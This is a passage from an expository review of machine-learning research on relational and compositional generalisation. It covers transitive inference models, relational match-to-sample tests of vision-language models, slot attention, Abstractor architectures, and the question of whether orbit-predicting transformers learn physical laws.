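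Whether a network can apply a relation to new objects also depends on how its inputs are encoded. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a harder task, in which a network is given two pairs of objects and has to determine whether both pairs show the same relation (both "same" or both "different"). Ordinary networks can generalise on this task if each object is encoded as a pattern over many input units. If each object had its own input unit, a new object would activate a unit whose weights had never been trained.

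A relation can also be a shortcut. For example, sharing words, as the HANS sentence pairs do, is a relation between two sentences, and a model could apply it to words it has never seen. A model may therefore apply a relational rule perfectly to new items and still give wrong answers, because the relation no longer predicts the label.

### Five meanings of relational understanding

When people say a model has broader or more relational understanding, they may mean at least five different things, each of which predicts success under a different kind of change.

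| What the model captures | Change it should survive | Change that could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between items | New items in a familiar relation | The relation stops predicting the answer |
| Objects and how they combine | Familiar parts in new combinations | Unfamiliar parts |
| Causes | A new environment where other correlations differ | A change in the causal mechanism itself |
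| Governing laws | Values outside the training range | Conditions in which the law fails |
| Wide knowledge | Inputs that are rare in one dataset but familiar from others | A shortcut that works in most of the training sources |

Evidence for one row is not evidence for the others. A pneumonia detector could represent every organ in a scan and how the organs are arranged, yet still rely on marks that identify the hospital. A model restricted to causes of the label would not use those marks, but it might still fail on a combination of symptoms that was absent from its training data.

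The first two meanings overlap because many tests of relations present familiar items in new pairs. The test that researchers have analysed most fully is one of them.

### Transitive inference

If A > B and B > C, then A > C. In a transitive inference task, the learner sees only neighbouring pairs from a hidden ranking, such as A > B, B > C and C > D, and then has to judge which item ranks higher in pairs like A and C. Psychologists have used the task with people and animals for decades. Accuracy usually rises with the distance between two items in the ranking, and pairs that include the first or last item are easier.

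The training pairs don't determine the answer, because they are consistent with both a ranking and a lookup table, and some real relations aren't transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, therefore treat the test as a measure of inductive bias, not of ability. Many networks are biased toward transitive answers. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* reports networks that generalised perfectly although they had no transitive structure before training.

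### A ranking plus a memorised term

Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, worked out what a simple model learns when the ranking has an exception. The model has fixed, random hidden features and fits only its output weights, by least squares with a penalty on their size. All the items are equally dissimilar, so the model has no surface features to use and can only learn the ranking or memorise pairs.

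Their theorem says that the model gives each item j a rank r_j. For a pair (j, k), let y be +1 if j beats k in the training data and −1 if it loses. The model's output is

- unseen pair: r_j − r_k
- trained pair: m·y + (1 − m)(r_j − r_k), where m = α/(α + 1/c)

A positive output means that j beats k. For unseen pairs, the output depends only on the difference in rank, while for trained pairs the model also adds a memorised answer with weight m.

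The number α measures how entangled the two items are in the hidden features. It is based on how similar the representations of two pairs are when the pairs share one item, such as (A, B) and (A, C). If the features add a code for the first item to a code for the second, this similarity is halfway between that of pairs with nothing in common and that of identical pairs, and α is 0. If sharing an item makes two pairs no more similar than pairs with nothing in common, α is 1. A standard network with one hidden layer of ReLU units has an α of about 0.15.

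The other number, c, is the effective regularisation parameter. A large c means a weak penalty on the weights. With α = 0.15, the memorised answer has a weight of 0.6 when c is 10 and 0.13 when c is 1.

At α = 0 the model can only rank, so it generalises to every unseen pair in a consistent ranking but cannot store an exception. At α = 1 all the ranks are zero and the model is a lookup table, which can store anything but does not generalise to unseen pairs.

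The memorised term has a simple origin. The output is the rank difference plus a separate term t for each trained pair, and the penalty is

(1/c) × [2Σr²/(1 − α) + Σt²/α].

A small α therefore penalises memorising heavily. If the rank difference misses the label by e, the best t minimises (e − t)² + t²/(αc). The solution is t = m·e, so the model memorises a fraction m of the ranking's error.

### How one exception distorts the ranking

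Now take nine items, where 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and so on down to 9, but 6 beats 4. Items 4, 5 and 6 form a loop. Cheng and Lippl want the model to memorise the loop and still rank everything outside it, so that item 3 beats item 7. This doesn't follow logically, but it seems a sensible guess. When they sampled poker hands with this structure, where one hand beats another if it wins more often, the guess was usually right.

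Substituting the best t back into the loss shows that the ranks minimise

Σr² + g Σ(r_winner − r_loser − 1)², with g = (1 − α)/(2(α + 1/c)),

where the second sum runs over the trained pairs. Solving this for nine items with a very weak penalty gives the following ranks.

| α | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
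| 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.15 | −0.55 | −1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

In the first row, the model treats the looped items as equals and ranks the rest correctly. In the second, item 6 has risen above item 4, because item 4 loses to both 3 and 6 and beats only 5, while item 6 beats both 4 and 7 and loses only to 5. Item 3 has to stay above item 4, but not by much, so it sinks with item 4, and item 7 rises with item 6. In the third row, item 7 has passed item 3, so the model wrongly predicts that 7 beats 3. It still answers all the trained pairs correctly, because with such a weak penalty it memorises them completely.

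For these nine items, the model judges 3 against 7 correctly only if

3α + 2/c < 1.

With a very weak penalty, that requires α to be below 0.33. Adding one item at each end of the ranking lowers this limit to 0.17, while adding two items to the loop lowers it only to 0.31. Without the exception, the model never makes this kind of mistake for any α below 1.

The condition also shows that regularisation can do harm. With α = 0.15, the model gets 3 against 7 wrong once c falls below about 3.6. At about c = 1, it also starts to get two training pairs wrong, 4 against 5 and 5 against 6, but still gets the exception right. A stronger penalty discourages memorising, so the distorted ranks influence the answers more. Similarly, a strong weight penalty lowered the bird classifier's accuracy on the exceptions.

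### Language models on the same task

Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned four small language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 families. They trained the models on questions such as whether one invented sports team would beat another. When the training questions included no exception, the models mostly judged unseen pairs correctly.

With one exception, the models still did better than chance on unseen pairs from the same side of the loop. Pairs from opposite sides were much less reliable, and some models scored below 50%, which means they had systematically learned the wrong order. Extra items outside the loop lowered accuracy more than extra items inside it, as the theory predicts. When Cheng and Lippl trained only the final layer and strengthened the penalty, accuracy on item 3 against item 7 eventually fell below chance, but accuracy on item 1 against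 item 3 did not.

The models' behaviour doesn't fully match the theory. For one popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how the weights can change, tightening the restriction did not act like a stronger penalty. The theory also leaves out anything the models had already learned about the items, but most models generalised better over real poker rankings than over reversed ones, at least when there was no exception.

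Geerts and colleagues found that how a model generalises depends on where it gets its information. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on a ranking of seven handwritten characters. When the ranking stayed the same throughout training, the network stored it in its weights and ordered unseen pairs correctly. In another version, each example had a new ranking and the prompt listed all the neighbouring pairs. This network learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer, so it failed on unseen pairs unless they included the first or last item.

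The second network learned transitive inference when its training questions included distant pairs. Another network could do it after training only on linear regression problems, with no rankings. Geerts and colleagues also asked seven large language models to picture the items either on a number line or on a circle. All but the smallest model answered better with the number line, and the difference was largest when the ranking contradicted ordinary knowledge, for example by making a goldfish larger than a whale.

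### Relational match-to-sample

In transitive inference, the alternative to learning a relation is memorisation. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) examines whether vision-language models use a relation or surface features, using a test that psychologists developed for children and apes.

The model sees two sample images and learns that both are, say, a "XXX". One might show a small, a large and a small circle, and the other the same size pattern in triangles of other colours. It then has to say which of two new images is also a XXX:

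- the relational match has the same pattern but new shapes and, where possible, new colours and sizes
- the object match reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern

Patterns of colour and size give 25 possible relations and 729 trials. Each trial appears twice with the answers swapped, so a model that always picks the first image scores 50%.

Neither answer is wrong, because the samples don't establish what XXX means. The score is the share of relational choices, so it measures a preference between two readings. A score well below 50% shows a consistent preference for familiar objects, while a score near 50% may show no preference. Young children often choose the object match and shift towards the relational one as they grow up.

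| Model | Direct answer | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50.0% | 49.5% |

Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini can detect the relation, since they usually choose it when they reason in writing first. Their low scores when answering directly reflect their default choices. Reasoning doesn't help every model, and the smallest Qwen model shows no preference either way.

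Larger models in a family usually chose the relation more often, but there were exceptions. InternVL3 scored 49.5% with 2 billion parameters, 28.9% with 8 billion and 100% with 38 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model had developed a preference for objects instead of the relation.

Models also chose the relation more often when each image contained more objects. The InternVL3 model with 14 billion parameters chose it 10% of the time with two objects and 83% of the time with twenty.

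Noise had the opposite effect. Minegishi and colleagues varied the colour and size of each object slightly, so that two "red" circles were no longer exactly the same red. At the strongest setting, Gemma-4 26B fell from about 100% to 92%, and the smaller Gemma-4 E4B from about 75% to 50%. Some of the drop may come from the noise making patterns ambiguous. In their example at the strongest colour noise, a green object looks closer to lime or yellow, although they describe the categories as unchanged.

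The perfect scores depend on the relation being easy. In another test, the two samples had only the number of objects in common, for example three red squares and three blue triangles. The models then chose between three green circles and five red squares. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching number 99.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.0% and GPT-5.4 82.5%. Gemma-4 26B scored 57.0%, after scoring 99.7% on the patterns, so a preference for one relation evidently doesn't guarantee a preference for another.

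The original design also had a possible shortcut. Each sample contained a single shape, and so did the relational match, but the object match mixed shapes, so a model could have chosen the image with one shape and ignored the pattern. Minegishi and colleagues tested six models with an object match that also had a single shape, and scores changed by less than two points. All six already scored close to 90% or higher, so this check provides little evidence about the models that preferred objects.

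### Object and relation circuits

Minegishi and colleagues then measured, at each layer of the open models, whether the internal activations for the sample images were more similar to those for the object match or the relational match. In two Qwen3.5 models, the early layers grouped the images by their objects and the later layers by their relation. The change occurred about 45% of the way through the model with 4 billion parameters and about 30% of the way through the one with 9 billion. It did not occur in the smallest model, which had no preference.

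Similarity alone doesn't show that these layers determine the answer. To test this, Minegishi and colleagues studied the attention heads in Gemma-4 26B, which move information between parts of the input. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from the same trial with the answers swapped. For most heads, this made almost no difference. One head near the end of the network strongly supported the relational answer, and one in an earlier layer supported the object answer. The researchers conclude that two circuits compete, one for objects and one for relations, and that the stronger one determines the model's direct answer.

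In a test of 60 judgements, switching off the three strongest relational heads reduced the share of relational choices from 100% to 50%, so the heads are necessary for the preference. But if an object circuit had been competing with them at full strength, removing them should have pushed the score below 50%, towards the object match. A score of 50% is more consistent with a model that has lost its basis for choosing, so the evidence for relational heads is stronger than the evidence for competition between circuits.

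It is also unclear what the heads do. The strongest one is in the 29th of 30 layers, where it might compute the relation or just pass on a choice that earlier layers already made. Switching off the same three heads lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, more than switching off three random heads did. This suggests they matter beyond the original task, although switching off heads that help to produce answers of any kind would have the same effect.

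Without its three relational heads, the model returned to 100% accuracy when it reasoned step by step. Written reasoning must therefore let the model find the relation through another mechanism, which Minegishi and colleagues have not yet identified.

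## Do architectures built around objects and relations generalise further?

The relational heads in Gemma-4 26B developed during ordinary training. Some researchers instead build objects or relations into the design of a network, so that the network has fewer ways to learn to rely on surface features. The main designs are graph networks, slot attention and the relational bottleneck. Each reuses one learned computation across something that may change, such as the number of items or the identity of the objects, and tends to help when that is what differs between training and use.

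### Graph networks

A graph is a set of nodes, such as people, joined by edges, such as "is the mother of". A graph network holds a vector hᵢ for every node and updates these vectors in rounds, a process known as message passing:

hᵢ ← U(hᵢ, Σⱼ M(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ)).

The function M computes a message to node i from each neighbour j, using the vectors of both nodes and eᵢⱼ, the type of edge between them. The function U combines the sum of the messages with the node's old vector. Both functions are small neural networks, and training sets their weights.

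Because M is the same for every edge and a sum doesn't depend on order, the network can handle any number of nodes in any order. An ordinary network that receives ten objects side by side has different weights for each position, so it may have to learn the same comparison separately for all 90 ordered pairs. However, information in a graph network moves only one edge per round, so after three rounds a node's vector cannot reflect anything more than three edges away.

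Messages can also carry the nodes' own features, so a graph network can still use a spurious one. Cagiano, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) found in *Graph-to-Table Interfaces Control Relational Generalisation* that removing those features doesn't remove every shortcut. They used CLUTRR, a set of family puzzles in which a model must reduce a chain of relations, such as "mother's brother", to a single relation, such as "uncle". They trained standard predictors, not graph networks, on chains of two or three links and tested them on chains of four to ten.

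One encoding recorded which relation stood at each position in the chain, and another only counted how often each relation appeared. Logistic regression was right 42.9% of the time with counts and 15.6% with positions, and two more flexible predictors also did better with counts. Counts did better even though they lose information, since "mother's father" and "father's mother" have the same counts but different answers. With positions, the predictors fitted the short chains almost perfectly by relying on the first few links, but those links no longer determine the answer on longer chains.

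A recurrent network, which applies the same update at every link much as a graph network does at every edge, reached 70.5% accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 89.8% on chains of four links to 52.7% on chains of ten. On GraphLog, a similar collection of puzzles with artificial rules, positions worked better than counts for two of the three predictors. Knowing that the input is purely relational is therefore not enough to predict which encoding will generalise.

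### Slot attention

A graph network needs to know what the nodes are, but an image is only a grid of pixels. Slot attention learns to divide it into objects, encoding each one as a separate vector, called a slot. Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024) describe the procedure in *Slot Abstractors*:

1. An image network turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each location, and adds a code for the position.
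2. The procedure creates a fixed number of slots by drawing random vectors from a learned distribution.
3. Each slot i produces a query vector qᵢ, and each location n produces a key vector kₙ and a value vector vₙ. The share of location n that goes to slot i is exp(qᵢ·kₙ/√D) / Σₘ exp(qₘ·kₙ/√D), where D is the number of entries in each vector and the sum runs over all the slots.
4. Each slot updates itself with an average of the values, weighted by its share of each location.
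5. After a few repetitions of steps 3 and 4, a decoder turns each slot into a partial picture and combines these into a reconstruction of the whole.

Training minimises the difference between the reconstruction and the original picture, so nobody has to label the objects.

Each location's shares add up to 1 across the slots, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. With two slots, if a location's scaled product is 2 with the first and 0 with the second, the first slot gets 88% of the location. In ordinary attention, each query's weights add up to 1 across locations instead, so several slots could all give most of their weight to the same object.

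Nothing guarantees that a slot will match an object. The method works well on synthetic scenes but less well on photographs. For photographs, Mondal and colleagues use a variant that reconstructs the features of a large pretrained vision network instead of pixels.

### The relational bottleneck

A slot still contains the object's colour, shape and texture, and later layers can use any of them. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) defines a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that lets only relations through to the later layers. For objects x₁, ..., x_N, these layers receive only the values r(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of different objects. If the correct answer depends only on these values, the bottleneck discards nothing useful, and the model has fewer wrong rules it could learn.

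The Abstractor, a modified transformer that Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Abstractors and Relational Cross-Attention*, is one way to build such a bottleneck. The standard operation in a transformer is self-attention, and the Abstractor replaces it with relational cross-attention. Both start by comparing every pair of items through learned functions q and k:

| | Self-attention | Relational cross-attention |
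|---|---|---|
| Relation between items i and j | Rᵢⱼ = q(xᵢ)·k(xⱼ) | Rᵢⱼ = q(xᵢ)·k(xⱼ) |
| Weight | wᵢⱼ = exp(Rᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(Rᵢₘ) | The same, or another function of Rᵢⱼ |
| Output for item i | Σⱼ wᵢⱼ v(xⱼ) | Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ |

In self-attention, the output is a weighted sum of the values v(xⱼ), which carry the features of the objects. Relational cross-attention replaces these values with symbols sⱼ. In the simplest version, sⱼ is a learned vector that stands for position j in the sequence, whatever object appears there. The objects then affect the output only through the relations between them, so two sequences with the same relations give the same output.

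For example, take the sequence dog, cat, dog. Suppose that the two animals' vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, that q, k and v leave them unchanged, and that the weights are simply the relations. An item then has a weight of 1 for each copy of itself and 0 for everything else:

| Sequence | Self-attention | Relational cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, dog | 2·dog, cat, 2·dog | s₁ + s₃, s₂, s₁ + s₃ |
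| car, plane, car | 2·car, plane, 2·car | s₁ + s₃, s₂, s₁ + s₃ |

If the later layers have learned to recognise the pattern in the dogs and cats, they will also recognise it in the cars and planes, because they receive the same input in both cases. After self-attention, they would instead receive vectors for the cars and planes that never occurred in training.

The bottleneck makes it harder to pass on object features but does not prevent it. The sum includes the relation of each item to itself, which in this example is the squared length of its vector. If cats had longer vectors than dogs, the output would reveal which was which. Altabaa and colleagues also prove that an Abstractor layer can approximate any continuous function of pairs, and some of these functions return a feature of one member of the pair and ignore the other.

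The way an architecture compares objects also has to suit the relation. Altabaa and colleagues created 64 random objects with a hidden ranking and trained networks on up to half of the ordered pairs. The Abstractor learned to judge pairs it had not seen. A simpler relational design called CoRelNet failed completely when it used the same function for q and k, because it then computed the same result for A and B in either order, while "ranks above" requires opposite answers. A version with two different functions succeeded.

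In a harder task, the networks had to sort sequences of ten objects. The Abstractor needed far fewer examples than a transformer of similar size, but replacing its relational cross-attention with standard cross-attention removed this advantage. Training first on a similar sorting task, with part of the ranking shuffled, helped the Abstractor but not the transformer. Both experiments, though, used the same objects for training and testing. The results show that the Abstractor learns a relation from less data, which should reduce overfitting, but not that it can apply the relation to unfamiliar objects.

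### Unfamiliar objects

The usual test with unfamiliar objects is ART, a set of abstract reasoning tasks that use 100 small characters as objects. In the hardest version, every training problem uses the same five characters, and the test problems use the other 95. There are four tasks:

- **Same/different:** decide whether two objects are identical.
- **Match-to-sample:** choose the pair with the same relation ("same" or "different") as a sample pair.
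- **Distribution of three:** complete a row so that it contains the same three objects as the row above.
- **Identity rules:** complete a row so that it follows the same pattern as the row above, such as ABA.

Webb and colleagues report that the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, an early network with a relational bottleneck, generalised well on identity rules in this version, while six other designs did not. But it received each object separately, whereas real images contain several objects at once, which a network has to find before it can compare them.

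*Mind the Gap*, by Kolner, Ortner and colleagues (2024), shows how much this matters. Their front end imitates eye movements. It measures how strongly each part of an image differs from its surroundings, takes a close-up of the part that stands out most, masks that area and repeats. This produces a series of close-ups and their locations. In the combined system, the Abstractor compares the close-ups to calculate the weights and uses the locations in place of symbols. The table gives accuracy with and without each component. Guessing gives 50% on the first two tasks and less on the others.

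| Network and input | Same/different | Match-to-sample | Distribution of three | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, whole image | 55.9% | 51.3% | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| Abstractor, whole image | 70.9% | 51.3% | 58.9% | 47.9% |
| Transformer, close-ups | 76.4% | 62.2% | 50.7% | 55.5% |
| Abstractor, close-ups | 97.7% | 96.3% | 98.4% | 96.8% |

The relational module was not sufficient on its own. On match-to-sample, adding it to the transformer didn't improve the score when the input was the whole image, but raised it by 34 points when the input was close-ups. This is likely because the networks without close-ups received the image as a grid of fixed patches. Two copies of the same character can fall differently across the grid, so their patches don't match. The Abstractor then compares the patches accurately, but the relations between patches can differ from those between objects.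 Kolner and colleagues found that discarding the empty patches isn't enough and that the close-ups have to be centred on the parts that stand out.

Slots can also supply the objects. In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) compare several reasoning modules that all receive slots from a pretrained encoder. The table also includes the Slot Abstractor, in which Mondal and colleagues combine slots with an Abstractor. Its scores come from Kolner and colleagues.

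| Module that receives the slots | Same/different | Match-to-sample | Distribution of three | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction network | 59.2% | 56.9% | 49.5% | 72.8% |
| Relation network | 77.3% | 61.6% | 52.1% | 66.0% |
| Transformer | 68.5% | 74.0% | 60.6% | 78.3% |
| OCRA | 87.9% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Slot Abstractor | 96.4% | 91.6% | 95.2% | 96.4% |
| Logic network | 98.6% | 88.5% | 84.4% | 91.5% |

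The interaction network is an early kind of graph network, and the relation network applies one learned function to every pair of slots. Both process objects in pairs but also pass on the objects' features, and they do no better overall than the transformer. OCRA, the Slot Abstractor and the logic network restrict what they pass on, and all three do much better. This is the best evidence that the bottleneck itself matters, since processing objects in pairs was not enough.

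Say Eren and colleagues designed the logic network in the last row themselves. It turns each number in a slot into bits that record which thresholds the number exceeds. With thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, 2.5 becomes 110. A small lookup table then takes the matching bits of two objects and returns a single bit. The network uses the same tables for every pair of objects. Further lookup tables process the results, and the final score is the number of ones in their output.

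The claim by Say Eren and colleagues that this makes the learned rules "feature-agnostic by construction" is too strong. A table for two bits has four entries, so there are 16 possible tables. Two of these report only whether the bits match, but four others copy or invert one object's bit and so pass on its feature. The high scores suggest that training mostly avoided such tables. The network is small, with 1.0 to 1.6 million parameters compared with OCRA's 2.1 million. It beats OCRA on two of the four tasks, but beats the Slot Abstractor only on same/different.

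Scores from slot-based systems also depend on which objects the slot encoder has learned to separate. Kolner and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, then tested them on 13 new families of shapes. The Slot Abstractor, whose slot encoder had trained only on the original shapes, averaged 72.8%, hardly better than an ordinary image network at 71.2%. The Abstractor with close-ups averaged 89.6%. In another test, with three-dimensional objects, the slot encoder had trained on the test shapes too, and the two systems scored about the same. The Abstractor with close-ups again scored higher when Kolner and colleagues added pyramids and rings that were new to both systems.

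### Unfamiliar rules

A model that can apply a familiar rule to new objects may still fail when the rule is new. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) tested this in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* with SimplifiedRPM, a task adapted from a type of intelligence test. In each problem, the model sees a row of three panels that follows one rule, such as "the shape stays constant", and must choose which of two other rows follows the same rule.

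Each of the 40 rules applies a relation to an attribute. Shang and colleagues trained networks to classify rows by 35 of the rules, then tested them on the other five. For instance, a network might have learned "constant number" and several rules about shape, but never "constant shape". For each test problem, the network's answer was whichever answer row it represented more similarly to the sample row. The researchers repeated this with 15 different choices of held-out rules.

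All four networks did better than guessing. The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), a structured relational model, made the fewest errors. A vision transformer, which has no special relational design, came second, ahead of another relational model, the Wild Relation Network (WReN). An ordinary image network came last.

SCL's design suits this test better than WReN's. WReN compares pairs of panels and adds up the results. SCL applies a single relational module to every attribute, so it can use what it learns about "constant" from number when it processes shape, and the test varies such combinations of relation and attribute. However, the four networks ranked in the same order on new rows that followed the trained rules, so SCL's advantage on unfamiliar rules may partly reflect how well it learned the familiar ones.

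Learning a rule well did not guarantee that a network could transfer it. All the networks learned arithmetic rules more accurately than logical ones, but several found arithmetic rules the hardest to apply to a new attribute. Shang and colleagues also found that training SCL moved the representations of different unseen rules further apart, which reduces errors, but confined them to the few directions that separate the training rules, which tends to increase errors.

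On a set of 130 problems from this task, 25 human participants made errors 27.0% of the time and SCL 26.8%. The rule pairs that were harder for SCL were mostly also harder for the participants, who spent longer on them (a rank correlation of 0.90).

### New combinations of familiar properties

ART and SimplifiedRPM test only relations. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* by Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) is the most thorough comparison that uses questions about the objects themselves. It tests whether a model that has seen red cubes and blue spheres can answer questions about blue cubes.

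They generated scenes in three styles. In CLEVRTex, the one with the largest differences between encoders, an object has one of eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials, which gives 192 combinations. Kapl and colleagues kept 20% of these for testing. They then built three training sets of the same size, each with 40,000 training images:

- easy, with the other 80% of the combinations
- medium, with 40%
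- hard, with 20%, or about 38 different objects.

A scene contains three to six objects and comes with about 42 questions.

The main comparison is between two ways of encoding the images. DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, produces a dense encoding with 256 vectors, one per image patch. The object-centric version applies slot attention to DINOv2's output and produces seven slots. A transformer with two or five layers then receives the encoded image and a question and chooses an answer. The table gives accuracy on the held-out combinations in CLEVRTex.

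| Encoding | Answering model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Small | 69.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Slots | Small | 76.5% | 71.2% | 55.6% |
| Dense | Large | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| Slots | Large | 82.5% | 73.3% | 55.5% |
| True properties | Large | 99.2% | 97.5% | 76.2% |
| No image | Large | 42.0% | 41.8% | 41.4% |

With the small answering model, slots raised accuracy at every level of difficulty, including by 5.6 points on the hard set. With the large one, they lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on the easy set and made almost no difference on the hard set. In the other two scene styles, slots changed the small model's accuracy by −0.3 to +1.6 points and the large model's by −3.5 to +0.4 points. A second pretrained network, SigLIP2, showed the same general pattern, with somewhat larger gains from slots.

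These figures favour the dense encoding in one respect, because an answering model needs about three times as much computation in total to process 256 vectors as to process seven. Kapl and colleagues therefore also compared the encodings at equal computation. On the easy set of Super-CLEVR, which uses scenes with vehicles, the dense encoding needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the best result with slots. With three times as much, it scored 3.5 points higher. On the hard set, slots did at least as well as the dense encoding at every computation budget.

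Kapl and colleagues also compared encodings of the same size, by compressing the dense encoding to seven vectors with a learned attention layer. With the large answering model on CLEVRTex, slots then led by 3.6 points on the easy set, 5.4 on the medium set and 1.7 on the hard set. In the other two styles, the differences were between −0.6 and +1.3 points. Expanding the slots to 256 vectors usually made them worse than both the original slots and the dense encoding. Slots therefore seem to summarise a scene well in a few vectors, but much of their advantage disappears when more vectors are available.

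The matched comparisons count only the answering model's computation. They leave out the slot encoder's 300,000 training steps on benchmark images, while DINOv2 received no further training. On the other hand, seven slots may be too few. With eleven slots, the large answering model scored 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8% on the three CLEVRTex sets, slightly above the dense encoding even on the easy set.

The drop in the row for true properties is harder to attribute to perception, because that model received the exact shape, size and material of every visible object. After training on the hard set, it answered 99.6% of questions correctly on familiar combinations but 76.2% on held-out ones.

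A possible explanation is that the hard set has so few combinations that a model can answer a question about the size of a cone from its material, without using its actual size. If the 38 objects in the hard set are a random selection, each pairing of shape and material that occurs comes in about 1.2 of the three sizes on average, compared with 2.4 in the easy set. This shortcut fails on the held-out combinations, where the link between material and size no longer holds. The results without images support this explanation. On familiar combinations, a model that saw only the questions scored 46.0% on the easy set and 52.8% on the hard set, but on held-out combinations its accuracy stayed at about 42%.

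Slots offer little protection against this shortcut. They separate objects from one another, but this test combines properties within an object in unfamiliar ways, and a slot stores all of an object's properties in one vector.

### Do the tasks favour the designs?

Researchers often devise a relational architecture and its test together. In ART, the answer doesn't depend on the identity of the objects, so a network that discards identity loses no useful information. In effect, the designer has specified which features are spurious. The transformer's near-chance scores still show that it doesn't learn the relation from ordinary training on the same data, which is a real result about inductive bias. But the relational network's advantage depends on the designer knowing beforehand that only relations matter. Tanaka and colleagues' restricted model was stable for the same reason, but less accurate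 on ordinary problems.

Relational tests can also contain shortcuts. On RAVEN, a popular set of puzzles similar to those in SimplifiedRPM, a model that saw the answer options but not the puzzle came close to the best scores of the time, according to Say Eren and colleagues. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of relational reasoning, whatever the architecture.

Most practical tasks also need object features. Relational cross-attention gives "dog, cat, dog" and "car, plane, car" identical representations, so later layers cannot identify which sequence contains animals. A pneumonia detector with a strict bottleneck might represent that two regions of the lung look different, but not what either looks like. To supply these features, Altabaa and colleagues run an ordinary encoder alongside the Abstractor, and the final layers use both. On five kinds of mathematics problem,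 such as solving equations and expanding polynomials, this combination learned faster than transformers of the same or smaller size.

However, the ordinary encoder brings back all the features that the bottleneck was meant to remove. If one of them is spurious and easy to learn, nothing in the design stops the model from learning to rely on it. The mathematics experiment could not reveal this problem because its test questions came from the same distribution as the training questions. The version that did best in that experiment also had a weaker bottleneck, because it used each item's features to choose that item's symbol.

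More data and computation can replace much of what these architectures provide. Altabaa and colleagues accept that a transformer can learn relational tasks with enough data. The largest general-purpose models chose the relational match almost every time without any of these designs. In Kapl and colleagues' experiments, the dense encoding did better than slots only with the large answering model and plenty of varied training images. On the easy set of MOVi-C, which shows household objects, it needed all 40,000 images to do so.

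But more computation alone did not close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar combinations. Answering models with 10 or 15 layers did no better than those with five. More variety in the training objects helped far more. With the large answering model and the dense encoding, replacing the hard CLEVRTex set with the easy one raised accuracy on held-out combinations by 30 points, while the largest gain from slots in the DINOv2 comparison was 12.3 points. In nearly every case, training on about 16,000 images from the easy set worked at least as well as training on 40,000 from the medium one.

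## Does accurate prediction show that a model has found the underlying law?

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which made accurate predictions of a planet's position possible. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to tides and falling objects. A neural network trained to predict orbits might learn something like Kepler's ellipses, something like Newton's law, or neither. If it had learned Newton's law, we would expect its predictions to remain accurate in situations that its training data didn't cover. Planetary motion is a good test case because researchers know the correct law and can simulate as many orbits as they like.

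### Two ways to continue an orbit

Place the sun at the origin and let r be the planet's distance from it. Every point (x, y) on the planet's ellipse satisfies

r + ux + vy = p,

where u, v and p are constants for that orbit. Each observed position gives one linear equation in these three unknowns, so three positions are enough to determine the ellipse. Kepler also found that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and this determines how far along the ellipse the planet will be at the next observation. Nothing in the calculation refers to mass or force.

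Newton's law gives the planet an acceleration of GM/r² towards the sun, where M is the sun's mass and G is a constant. If the observations are a short time Δt apart, then

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous − Δt² × GM × current / r³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term adds the sun's pull. This method needs only the planet's two most recent positions, provided GM is known.

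On ordinary orbits the two methods give nearly the same answers, so accurate predictions there can't show which one a network has learned.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the next positions from past positions alone. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that from repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

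They then tested whether the transformer had learned Newton's mechanics with a method they call the inductive bias probe, which examines how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new data. The method needs a description of the state, meaning whatever determines the future according to the law. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe works as follows:

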